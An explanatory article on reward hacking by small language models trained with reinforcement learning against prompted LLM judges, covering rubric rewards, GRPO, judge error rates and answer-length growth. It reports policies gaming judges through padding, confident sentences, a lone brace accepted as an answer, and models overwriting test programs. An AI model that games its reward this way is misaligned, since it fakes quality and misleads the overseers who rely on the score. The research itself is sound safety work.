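# Reward hacking by small language models trained against a prompted judge

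## What does it mean to train a small model against a prompted judge?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure scores the output with a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. In mathematics and programming, the procedure can be an ordinary program that checks the final answer against a known solution. Medical advice and creative writing can't be checked this way, so developers often have a second language model grade each answer according to written instructions. This second model is a prompted judge if it is a general-purpose model that wasn't trained to grade.

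Judges make mistakes, and the policy earns reward for whatever the judge approves. Reward hacking occurs when, over hundreds of training steps, the policy drifts towards answers that exploit these mistakes, so that scores rise while the quality of the answers stays the same or falls. Much of the published evidence comes from small policies, with roughly 0.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

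### One training step

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly plain version of the loop. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on about 20,000 medical questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. One of the questions was how much sodium bicarbonate a 50-year-old man who weighs 65 kg and has severe metabolic acidosis (blood that is far too acidic) should get in the first four hours.

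The policy first writes 16 answers to the question. It picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ. One may recommend a cautious dose and another the full calculated amount. The training program then pastes the question, the answer and the grading criteria into a template and sends the result to the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) prints such a template in full. It instructs the judge to act as an expert evaluator and to give, for every criterion, a short explanation and a true-or-false verdict in a machine-readable format. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must cover all of them to meet it. If the criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", however, one example is enough. In practice, judges often broke the all-parts rule and passed answers that covered only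 some of what a criterion required.

The judge's reply is text, so the program has to extract the verdict from it. In the setup for mathematics problems described in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026), the program takes the last verdict in the judge's output and treats an unreadable reply as a rejection. From the policy's response, it passes the judge the last boxed final answer or, if there is no box, the last 1,000 characters. The judge therefore still receives text from a response that has no final answer.

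Once every answer has a reward, the algorithm updates the policy and the next step begins with new questions. Lyu and colleagues use 32 problems per step and 8 answers per problem, so the judge scores 76,800 answers in a run of 300 steps. The judge does not change during the run, so an error that earns a high reward at step 50 will usually still earn one at step 250.

### Kinds of judge

A rule-based checker is a fixed program, such as one that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal. A learned reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers. It outputs a number and does not follow written instructions. Such models need many comparisons and tend to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, which is part of the reason Gunjal and colleagues give for seeking an alternative. A fine-tuned judge reads a prompt and writes a verdict,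 as a prompted judge does, but it has been trained further to grade.

Fine-tuning a judge doesn't necessarily make it harder to fool. Lyu and colleagues compared a prompted 1.5-billion-parameter model with a judge fine-tuned from the same model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the prompted model. The two judges used somewhat different prompts, so fine-tuning may not be the whole cause.

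Judges also differ in what they can compare an answer with. An answer-checking judge receives the correct answer and decides whether the policy's answer matches it. Most of the prompted judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiments received only the two answers, without the question, and were instructed to return 1 if the answers were mathematically equivalent and 0 if they were not or if the policy's answer was nonsense. A quality judge scores answers to open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer.

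Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways to set up a quality judge. In the simplest, the judge rates an answer from 1 to 10 and is told only that 1 is very poor and 10 is excellent. Another version adds a reference answer for comparison. The rest use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria usually written for the particular question. Either the judge rules on each criterion and the program adds up the results, or the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating. Policies trained on that overall rating scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on the medical benchmark HealthBench than policies trained on the bare 1–10 rating. But GPT-4o-mini graded both the benchmark and the training answers, so some of the gain may reflect a better fit to that particular judge.

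### The reward and the update

In the version where the program does the adding, the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = (sum of wₖ × sₖ) / (sum of wₖ)

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also contain negative criteria, which describe faults. When a fault is absent, Mahmoud and colleagues credit the answer with the absolute value of that criterion's weight. They then divide the total by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

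The bicarbonate question has a seven-criterion rubric. In the reference solution, the total deficit is 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of chemical amount), but the patient receives only about 150 mEq in the first four hours because rapid correction is risky. The table applies Mahmoud and colleagues' formula to that rubric and four invented answers.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
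|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the correct formula | 5 | met | met | met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq in the first four hours | 5 | met | met (judge's error) | not met | not met |
| Explains why the first correction is partial | 4 | met | not met | not met | not met |
| Shows the steps leading to 780 mEq | 3 | met | met | met | not met |
| Interprets the base deficit | 2 | not met | not met | not met | not met |
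| Uses the patient's own data | 3 | met | met | met | met |
| Fault: omits the risk of overcorrection | −1 | absent | present | present | present |
| **Points out of 23** | | 21 | 16 | 11 | 8 |
| **Reward** | | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

Answers B and C both recommend giving the full 780 mEq at once, which is dangerous. B also ends by confidently calling this a safe initial dose, and the judge wrongly marks the dosing criterion as met. The judge grades C correctly, but C still receives nearly half the available reward because the rubric awards points for sound working.

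Most of the studies in this area turn rewards into updates with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It compares each answer only with the other answers to the same question. The advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. The algorithm makes the words of an answer with a positive advantage more probable and those of an answer with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to its size and within a limit on how far one update may go. For the four answers above, the advantages are +1.41, +0.40, −0.61 and −1.21. Had the judge graded B correctly, B would have tied with C and both would have had an advantage of −0.36. One wrong tick thus turns a push away from B's style of answer into a push towards it.

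Only reward differences within a group affect the update, so a judge's leniency has no effect if it applies equally to every answer, and the policy learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all equal. For the same reason, a wrongly accepted answer has more influence when the rest of its group fails, as happens on hard questions.

Some runs limit how much the policy changes by adding a KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the policy before training. The algorithm subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the objective, so a change to the policy helps only if it raises the reward by more than it raises the penalty. The penalty is large when the policy often writes odd strings that the starting model would almost never write.

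*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) includes a comparison of training with and without a KL penalty on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The judge, a prompted model with 1.5 billion parameters, saw the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5, so it was partly an answer-checking judge and partly a quality judge. Without the penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy on the test problems peaked early, and the policy began producing surplus brackets and made-up HTML tags. With the penalty, rewards stayed more moderate and the policy avoided the worst of the hacking.

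The penalty also holds back useful changes, and many runs omit it, including those by Lyu and colleagues. A small penalty does not guarantee that a policy won't exploit its judge. Mahmoud and colleagues used one with a coefficient of 0.01, and their policy still learned to exploit a weak judge. Results from runs with and without the penalty are not directly comparable.

### A definition of reward hacking

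Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split the judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = real quality + bias + noise

Noise is random error, such as a judge rating the same answer 7 once and 8 the next time. It mostly cancels out over thousands of answers. Bias is error in a consistent direction. If the judge in the example above regularly gives higher scores to answers that close with a confident sentence, even when the recommendation is unsound, training will reinforce such sentences until most answers have one. On this definition, reward hacking occurs when the average bias term grows during training while average real quality stalls or falls.

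The definition concerns change over time, so if a judge has always been too generous by the same amount, it is inaccurate but the policy isn't hacking it. The definition also excludes the part of a run in which the policy is learning exploits while its answers are still improving. This overlap seems to be common. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weak judge, three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria, by weight, at the first measurement, before quality had levelled off.

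Two different problems can make the score differ systematically from real quality, and both count as bias in the equation. The judge may misapply the rubric, as with answer B, or the rubric may leave something out, so that even a judge that applies it perfectly overrates a long, padded answer. Mahmoud and colleagues treat these separately because a more accurate judge can fix only the first.

### Measuring quality from outside the loop

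The equation can't be solved directly because a training run records only the left-hand side. The real quality of open-ended answers can be measured only through somebody's judgement, and Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to collect dense human ratings throughout training. Researchers therefore call the training judge's score the proxy reward and look for an independent measure to compare it with.

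One option is a gold judge, a stronger model that grades the policy's answers from time to time and never contributes to the reward. The main reason not to train on the stronger judge is cost. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, GPT-4o-mini. They could afford to run it every 20 steps on a separate set of questions, and they watched for the point at which the two judges' scores diverged.

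A gold judge can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models and checked it against about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels from human experts in each of two fields, medicine and science. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, a measure of agreement with a maximum of 100. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge used for training, scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap is smaller than one might expect from the word "gold", although human experts disagree with one another to a similar degree. In the study by Wang and colleagues, two authors regraded answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the reference judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. They followed the same rubric as the judge, so the check supports the judge's reading of the rubric but provides little evidence about whether the rubric captures quality.

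The other option is a hidden answer key. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy on math problems with whole-number answers and used a rule-based checker to record which responses were correct, without passing that information to the policy. The checker agreed with a blind hand audit on 195 of 200 responses, and all five disagreements were correct answers that the policy had failed to put in a box. This method is much more reliable than a second model's opinion, but it works only where a program could have supplied the reward, so such experiments are best read as laboratory models of the open-ended case.

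### Which policies count as small

The policies in these studies have 1.5 billion parameters (Lyu and colleagues), 4 billion (Wang and colleagues, who call theirs compact), 7 billion (Gunjal and colleagues, and the main runs of Mahmoud and colleagues) or between 1.7 and 8 billion (Yang and colleagues). Mahmoud and colleagues also trained policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters for comparison, which are above the 8-billion cut-off for small models used here. That cut-off is a convention, and no known change in behaviour occurs at that size. It applies only to the policy, and the judge can be much larger. Wang and colleagues trained their policy against a judge of 27 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues used judges of 0.5 to 35 billion.

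## Why is reward hacking in this setting so well documented?

Reward hacking in this setting is well documented for two well-supported reasons: small policies readily exploit prompted judges, and the experiments cost little to run. If there are many cases because judges are easy to fool, similar hacking should occur wherever such judges supply the reward. However, the number of cases is weak evidence of how often hacking happens in the training of large commercial models if it mainly reflects the low cost of the experiments.

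### Judges tend to err by accepting

Before choosing judges for their training runs, Mahmoud and colleagues had seven candidates grade answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions. Qwen2.5-7B had written the answers before any reinforcement learning. The researchers compared each verdict with the majority vote of a panel of three frontier models. In the table, a false positive is a criterion that the judge marked as met and the panel marked as unmet, and a false negative is the reverse.

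| Judge | Medicine: false positives (%) | Medicine: false negatives (%) | Science: false positives (%) | Science: false negatives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 7.7 | 1.4 | 8.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | 7.7 | 2.9 | 13.0 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

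The figures in the table are percentages of all verdicts, and the judge and the panel agreed on the rest. A judge can make a false positive only on an unmet criterion, so its false-positive rate (the share of unmet criteria that it accepts) is higher than the figure in the table. For instance, if half of the medical criteria were unmet, Qwen3-30B-A3B would be accepting about 74% of the unmet ones.

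All seven judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit in both fields, though the difference was only half a percentage point for GPT-OSS-20B in medicine. An overly strict panel could account for some of this, since one of its members, GPT-5.4, leaned towards rejection compared with the other two. But a strict panel can't easily explain a judge that makes 37 false positives for every false negative.

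Language-model judges also tend to accept wrong answers on other kinds of task. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model judge had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model that had a false-positive rate of only 2.0% in one test but rejected 39.2% of the correct responses.

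One plausible reason reward hacking is so well documented in this setting is that a judge without a reference answer can only assess whether a solution looks right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that such a judge scores plausibility rather than correctness, so the policy can find wrong answers that convince it. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (separate from the work of Wang and colleagues), measured how often judges accepted wrong answers before the policy was trained against them. The judges saw a school-level arithmetic problem and a proposed solution, and had to answer yes or no. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers. At that threshold, the judges also accepted between 16% and 56% of the policy's wrong answers.

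### Why wrongly accepted answers do more damage

A high error rate does not by itself produce hacking. Suppose a judge makes its mistakes at random. Gupta and Joshi write the expected reward as

expected reward = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) × r*

where r* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and ρ⁻ is the share of correct answers that it rejects. With ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, a wrong answer earns 0.3 on average and a correct one 0.9. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so training still favours correct answers, only with a difference of 0.6 between them where a perfect judge would give 1. (The division by the group's spread changes the size of the effect further.) Policies can learn through a surprising amount of such noise. When Lv and colleagues, in an experiment that the survey covers, flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B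 still reached 72% on MATH-500, against 76% with clean rewards.

Judge errors have a different effect when they follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce. A judge that consistently rejects good answers in an unusual format slows learning, but the policy can often avoid this by changing the format. If the judge consistently accepts a certain kind of bad answer, training makes such answers more common. A judge's tendency to accept bad answers therefore matters more than its overall accuracy would suggest.

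The judge and its prompt also stay fixed while the policy adapts to them. Yang and colleagues point out that many rubric criteria are generic phrases that recur across questions, such as a requirement that the answer be well organized. An easy way to satisfy such a criterion earns reward throughout training, on every question whose rubric includes it. The policy also gets many attempts. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs used 12,519 questions, 16 answers per question and five passes through the data, or about a million graded answers. A trick that appears once in 10,000 answers would appear about 100 times in such a run, even if it never became more common.

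Accuracy figures from before training therefore hold only for a limited time. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems that change during training, points out that fixed criteria can miss new kinds of answer, so researchers need to test a judge on what the policy writes as training proceeds. Gupta and Joshi report a related result from outside reinforcement learning. As the model writing the answers became stronger, the share of wrong answers that one reference-free judge caught fell from 68% to 17%.

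Still, a policy doesn't find every flaw in its judge. Lyu and colleagues searched 174,760 responses from their starting policy for 14 known families of judge-fooling text and found only 19 examples. Three ordinary runs against a vulnerable judge produced no exploitation in 300 steps, so the researchers had to plant the patterns by fine-tuning to study them. By contrast, the wrong answers that fooled Wang's judges were mostly fluent solutions with a faulty plan or an arithmetic error, and a weak policy writes plenty of those without such fine-tuning.

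### What the experiments cost

Researchers train models against weak judges mainly to save money. According to Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini costs $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) that it reads and $0.60 per million that it writes. Claude Sonnet 4.6, their gold judge, costs $3 and $15.

If each grading call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 500 (assumed round numbers), grading a million answers would cost about $750 with GPT-4o-mini and $16,500 with Sonnet. Checking the judge against a strong panel is far cheaper because it requires grading far fewer answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel graded 300 answers every 25 steps, or roughly 6,000 per run, which would cost about $100 per panel member at Sonnet's price. So for a few hundred dollars, researchers can detect when a cheap judge's scores drift away from a strong panel's.

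Small policies also need little hardware. Lyu and colleagues used about 242 GPU-hours for 46 training runs plus their audits and pilot experiments. The policy and the judge shared a single graphics card, and a main run took 4.8 hours on average. Runs in which an exploit took over finished in 2.7 hours because the responses had become so short. Wang also completed 46 runs, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in about 67 GPU-hours. Wang automated much of the labour as well. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code, launched and monitored the runs and drafted the paper, while Wang designed the stages and checked the results.

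Compute use rises steeply from there. A single run with Mahmoud and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy took about 580 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for about a day and a half), and one with their 32-billion-parameter policy took about 3,100. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used reasoning judges, which write out a chain of thought before each verdict. Its longest runs took about 120 hours on 64 GPUs, half of which only hosted the judge. That is about 7,700 GPU-hours per run, more than 30 times what Lyu and colleagues used for their whole study. The studies used different GPUs, so these ratios are rough, but they are large enough to explain why experiments with many repetitions and control runs almost always use small models.

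### How prompted judges came to supply the reward

Language models first influenced the reward indirectly. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic had a model compare pairs of answers against a short list of written principles, then used the comparisons to train a separate reward model that scored the policy. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google used an off-the-shelf model to label pairs of summaries in a similar way. People liked the resulting policy's summaries about as much as those of a policy trained on human comparisons.

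Also in 2023, Zheng and colleagues published *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which examined prompted judges as a substitute for human graders of chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But the judges tended to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position (often the first), and possibly their own answers. They sometimes accepted wrong solutions to maths problems they could solve themselves. A preference for long answers somewhat distorts the ranking in an evaluation, and in reinforcement learning it can also lead the policy to write longer answers.

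Prompted judges spread as a direct source of reward in 2025, after automatic checkers had produced strong results in mathematics and programming. Gunjal and colleagues and several other groups used rubrics to extend the method to medicine, science and instruction following. The new rubrics listed criteria for each question, whereas *Constitutional AI* had used one set of principles for everything. Reward hacking appeared almost at once. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a November 2025 paper by He and colleagues, whose policies learned to fool rubric judges with stray artefacts and wordy self-evaluations, and who added criteria against these tricks. In papers like that one, hacking was an obstacle to training a better model. In 2026 it became a research subject of its own, and seven of the eight studies below date from that year.

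| Study | Date | Policy | Judge | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | July 2025 | Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted: GPT-4o-mini | Medical questions | Higher benchmark scores |
| Liu and colleagues | March 2026 | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned: Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | General instructions | Ordinary judges hacked; reasoning judges led to answers that fooled the gold judge too |
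| Mahmoud and colleagues | May 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B (also 14B and 32B) | Prompted: GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B | Medical and science questions | Weak judge hacked; strong judge hacked less |
| Wang and colleagues | June 2026 | Qwen3-4B | Prompted: Qwen3.5-27B, with one added bias per run | Instruction following, health | Six of eight runs hacked |
| Zhou | July 2026 | Qwen3 | Prompted: the policy's own verdicts | School arithmetic | Pass rate rose from 72% to 94%; accuracy stayed at 20% |
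| Yang and colleagues | August 2026 | Qwen3, 1.7B to 8B | Prompted: GPT-4o-mini | Medical and science questions | Gold score peaked, then fell |
| Wang | October 2026 | Qwen2.5, 0.5B and 1.5B | Prompted: eight models, 0.6B to 8B | School arithmetic | Acceptance rose; accuracy stayed flat or fell |
| Lyu and colleagues | November 2026 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Seven models, four prompted and three fine-tuned | Maths with whole-number answers | Planted exploits took hold in 12 of 33 runs |

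### Gaps in the record

Every study in the table trains a Qwen model, and only Liu and colleagues also train a policy from another family. In the wider field, 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use Qwen. This could matter a good deal, because Qwen models sometimes respond to training differently from others. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Khalifa and colleagues gave six models a small amount of exposure to cheating on programming tasks before reinforcement learning. Two, both Qwen models, began to hack within 100 steps, while the others hacked little or not at all. These models cheated by overwriting a test program, so the result may not carry over to judges, but it is a reason to be careful about treating Qwen's behaviour as typical.

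The studies also use a narrow range of judges. Three of the eight use GPT-4o-mini, which made about twice as many false positives as GPT-OSS-20B on medical criteria and more than three times as many on science. Some of the best-known results may therefore reflect a poor judge that developers could now replace.

Nearly all of the runs use GRPO. Wang mentions one exception, a 2025 study of creative writing by Raychev and colleagues, which used a method that learns from pairs of answers. GRPO divides by the group's spread, which gives extra weight to a rare success, so an algorithm without that step might amplify exploits at a different rate. Wang trained without a KL penalty, as did Lyu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues omitted it by default because they had found that it didn't improve results. A developer who applies a substantial penalty may see less hacking, or see it later.

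Many runs are also short. Wang's lasted 150 to 250 steps, and Lyu and colleagues stopped at 300. In three of the six hacked runs that Wang and colleagues describe, the exploit became measurable only after step 300, so those judges would have looked safe in an experiment that stopped there. Expensive runs are rarely repeated, and Mahmoud and colleagues could afford only one for each configuration. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of long tasks in which a model acts as an agent and uses tools.

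Some studies induce reward hacking deliberately, which makes it even harder to estimate how common the problem is. Lyu and colleagues planted exploits in the policy, and Wang and colleagues added a bias to the reward. These are sensible ways to study a mechanism, but they don't show how often hacking occurs naturally.

Selective publication probably inflates the apparent rate further. A run in which the score rises while the answers get much worse makes a striking paper, whereas a run in which the model doesn't exploit the judge is more likely to go unreported or to appear as a success for a new training method. Some of the studies guard against this. Wang fixed the specification of each stage before its runs and reported the deviations, and Lyu and colleagues included the 21 main runs in which their planted exploits never took hold. But these safeguards apply only within a study, and the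 published cases don't show how many developers have trained against a prompted judge without trouble.

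## Why do the answers get longer?

Longer answers are the best-known symptom of training against a prompted judge. In a medical training run by Mahmoud and colleagues, with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Answers can get longer with or without reward hacking. The judge may give higher scores to longer text that adds nothing, or the rubric may award points for whatever an answer includes and deduct few for padding. GRPO's loss (the quantity the algorithm minimizes) can also lengthen answers, even when the reward is accurate. Some longer answers are also better. Before training, the policy in the medical run earned only about 28% of the available credit for content, so its answers had a lot of room for useful additions.

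### Length growth under earlier methods

Answers were already getting longer when most rewards came from learned reward models. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: general questions (WebGPT), technical questions (Stack) and assistant conversations (RLCD). To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, they grouped answers from before and after training into 20-token length bins and compared average rewards within each bin. If the policy had learned to write better answers, it should have earned more than the starting model at the same length. On WebGPT, higher rewards at the same length accounted for only 2% of the total gain.

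The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by their closeness to a target length. The win rates below show how often a group of prompted OpenAI models chose the trained policy's answer over the starting model's.

| Dataset | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
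|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. But the evaluators responded to more than length. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the policy with the learned reward. Choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model raised the average to 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy reached its target by writing more descriptive answers. If so, a reward that didn't measure quality still produced some useful elaboration.

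Length also grew when a model graded itself. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 70B using its own grades for its answers. The model was far larger than the small models considered here, and its training had included examples of grading, so the judge was partly fine-tuned. The grading prompt awarded up to five points. An answer could earn the first despite irrelevant content, the second by addressing a substantial part of the question and the fourth by being comprehensive. Only the fifth required the answer to have no extraneous information. Over three versions of the model, the answers became longer and the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%.

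Researchers have since tried to remove this advantage with the length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often a model would win if both sides wrote answers of similar length. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a follow-up to the self-rewarding work, includes a run without its usual control on length. In that run, the answers got longer and the ordinary win rate rose, but the length-controlled rate fell. The two rates differed more in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), in which a learned reward model ranked the answers of a 7-billion-parameter policy. After three rounds without a length penalty, the policy's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition. Its length-controlled win rate was 12%, far below its ordinary win rate.

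### Do judges prefer longer text?

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested this preference directly, without training a policy. The test used 50 pairs of answers, each with a base answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long. The expanded version elaborated on the base answer but added no new facts, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The score was the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. A score of +1 would mean that the judge always chose the longer answer.

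| Judge | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 |

Claude Sonnet 4 had a slight preference for shorter answers. With 50 pairs, −0.12 means that it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one. Judges differ enough that a developer can't assume a given model prefers longer answers and should test it.

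Each of the 25 pairs in a second set contained a complete answer and a copy cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of the pairs. Llama and the Gemini models could therefore detect missing content, but they also gave credit for padding.

These results don't translate directly into rewards, because Soumik's judges compared two answers side by side, while the judge in a GRPO run normally scores each answer separately. The two Gemini judges may also have favored the expansions because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote them.

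In the training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, only the judge differed within each field. In medicine, answers grew 4.1-fold under GPT-4o-mini and 2.8-fold under the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. In science, they grew 2.4-fold and 1.6-fold. With one run per setup, some of the difference could be chance, but it has the same direction in both fields. The weaker judge probably encouraged longer answers, but much of the growth remained under the better judge, which suggests that the judge's errors were only part of the cause.

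### Rubrics that mostly reward content

A rubric can encourage padding even if the judge has no preference for long text. Suppose the question is how to treat a mild ankle sprain at home, and the rubric has four positive criteria. A short answer recommends rest and ice. A padded answer says the same, then adds a paragraph of vague remarks about supporting the joint and seeking advice when worried, and wrongly recommends heat on the first day. The percentages are assumed chances that the judge will mark each criterion as met.

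| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends rest | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Recommends ice, with a time limit | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Recommends a compression bandage | 2 | 0% | 30% |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 2 | 0% | 50% |
| **Expected reward** | | **0.60** | **0.76** |

The padding adds 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.6 expected points out of 10. The bad advice about heat doesn't lower the score because no criterion mentions it. Once an answer meets every criterion, more padding doesn't raise the score, but the reward still gives the model no reason to shorten the answer.

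Now add a fault criterion with a weight of −2 for incorrect advice, and credit an answer with 2 points when the judge finds no such fault. The maximum becomes 12 points and the short answer earns 8, or 0.67. If the judge always notices the error about heat, the padded answer falls to 0.63. If the judge notices it only half the time, the padded answer earns 0.72 and still wins. In general, an addition raises the expected reward when

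sum of (pₖ × wₖ) > sum of (qⱼ × vⱼ)

where pₖ is the chance that the addition newly earns criterion k, with weight wₖ, and qⱼ is the chance that the judge newly penalizes fault j, with weight vⱼ. In this example, padding stops paying only if the judge catches the error more than 80% of the time. When the rubric has no criterion that an addition could violate, the right-hand side is zero and any chance of extra credit is enough.

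Real rubrics can come close to that extreme. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, held 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content held only 8.6%. The imbalance is understandable, since an expert can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than all the ways it might mislead.

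During the run with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy's score rose from 27.6% to 42.5% on the presence criteria and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% on the avoidance criteria. The researchers also compared answers to the same question at eight points in training, to control for differences in difficulty between questions. Longer answers tended to meet more of the presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53), but length had essentially no relation to the avoidance criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones, though not a higher proportion of incorrect claims. This fits the ankle example, where each added statement brings some chance of credit and some chance of error. However, this evidence is correlational, and the researchers did not train a second policy on rebalanced rubrics to test whether the imbalance causes answers to get longer.

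### A length bias in GRPO's loss

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified a cause that has nothing to do with judges. Standard GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, then divides the answer's contribution to the loss by its number of tokens. The weight on each token is therefore

Aᵢ / |oᵢ|

where Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i and |oᵢ| is its length. Take two bad answers that both have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens and the other with 400. The weight per token is −0.01 in the short answer and −0.0025 in the long one, so training discourages the long answer's words only a quarter as strongly. Among good answers the effect reverses, and the short one receives the stronger encouragement. Over many steps, the policy tends to make its failures longer and its successes shorter.

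The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with competition maths problems and a rule-based checker. They compared standard GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by answer length or by the spread of rewards within a group. Answers grew under both algorithms while the reward was rising. They kept growing under standard GRPO after reward gains slowed, but Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. Five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, also divided by length, so the problem isn't confined to GRPO.

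Experiments in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also suggest that failed answers play a role, since models trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than models trained on correct answers alone. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that existing corrections to the loss, including Dr. GRPO, remove only part of the length bias. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists reward models' preference for length and GRPO's loss as separate plausible causes of verbosity, and notes that no one has directly studied how either affects code quality.

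The bias is harder to predict in a rubric run than in maths. Most answers earn partial credit, so even a good answer can have a negative advantage. The loss favours longer answers among those that score below average and shorter ones among the rest. If padded answers regularly score above average, dividing by length slows their spread. The bias may therefore add to length growth in some runs and reduce it in others, and the maths results can't show which effect dominates under a prompted judge.

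### A run in which the loss is an unlikely cause

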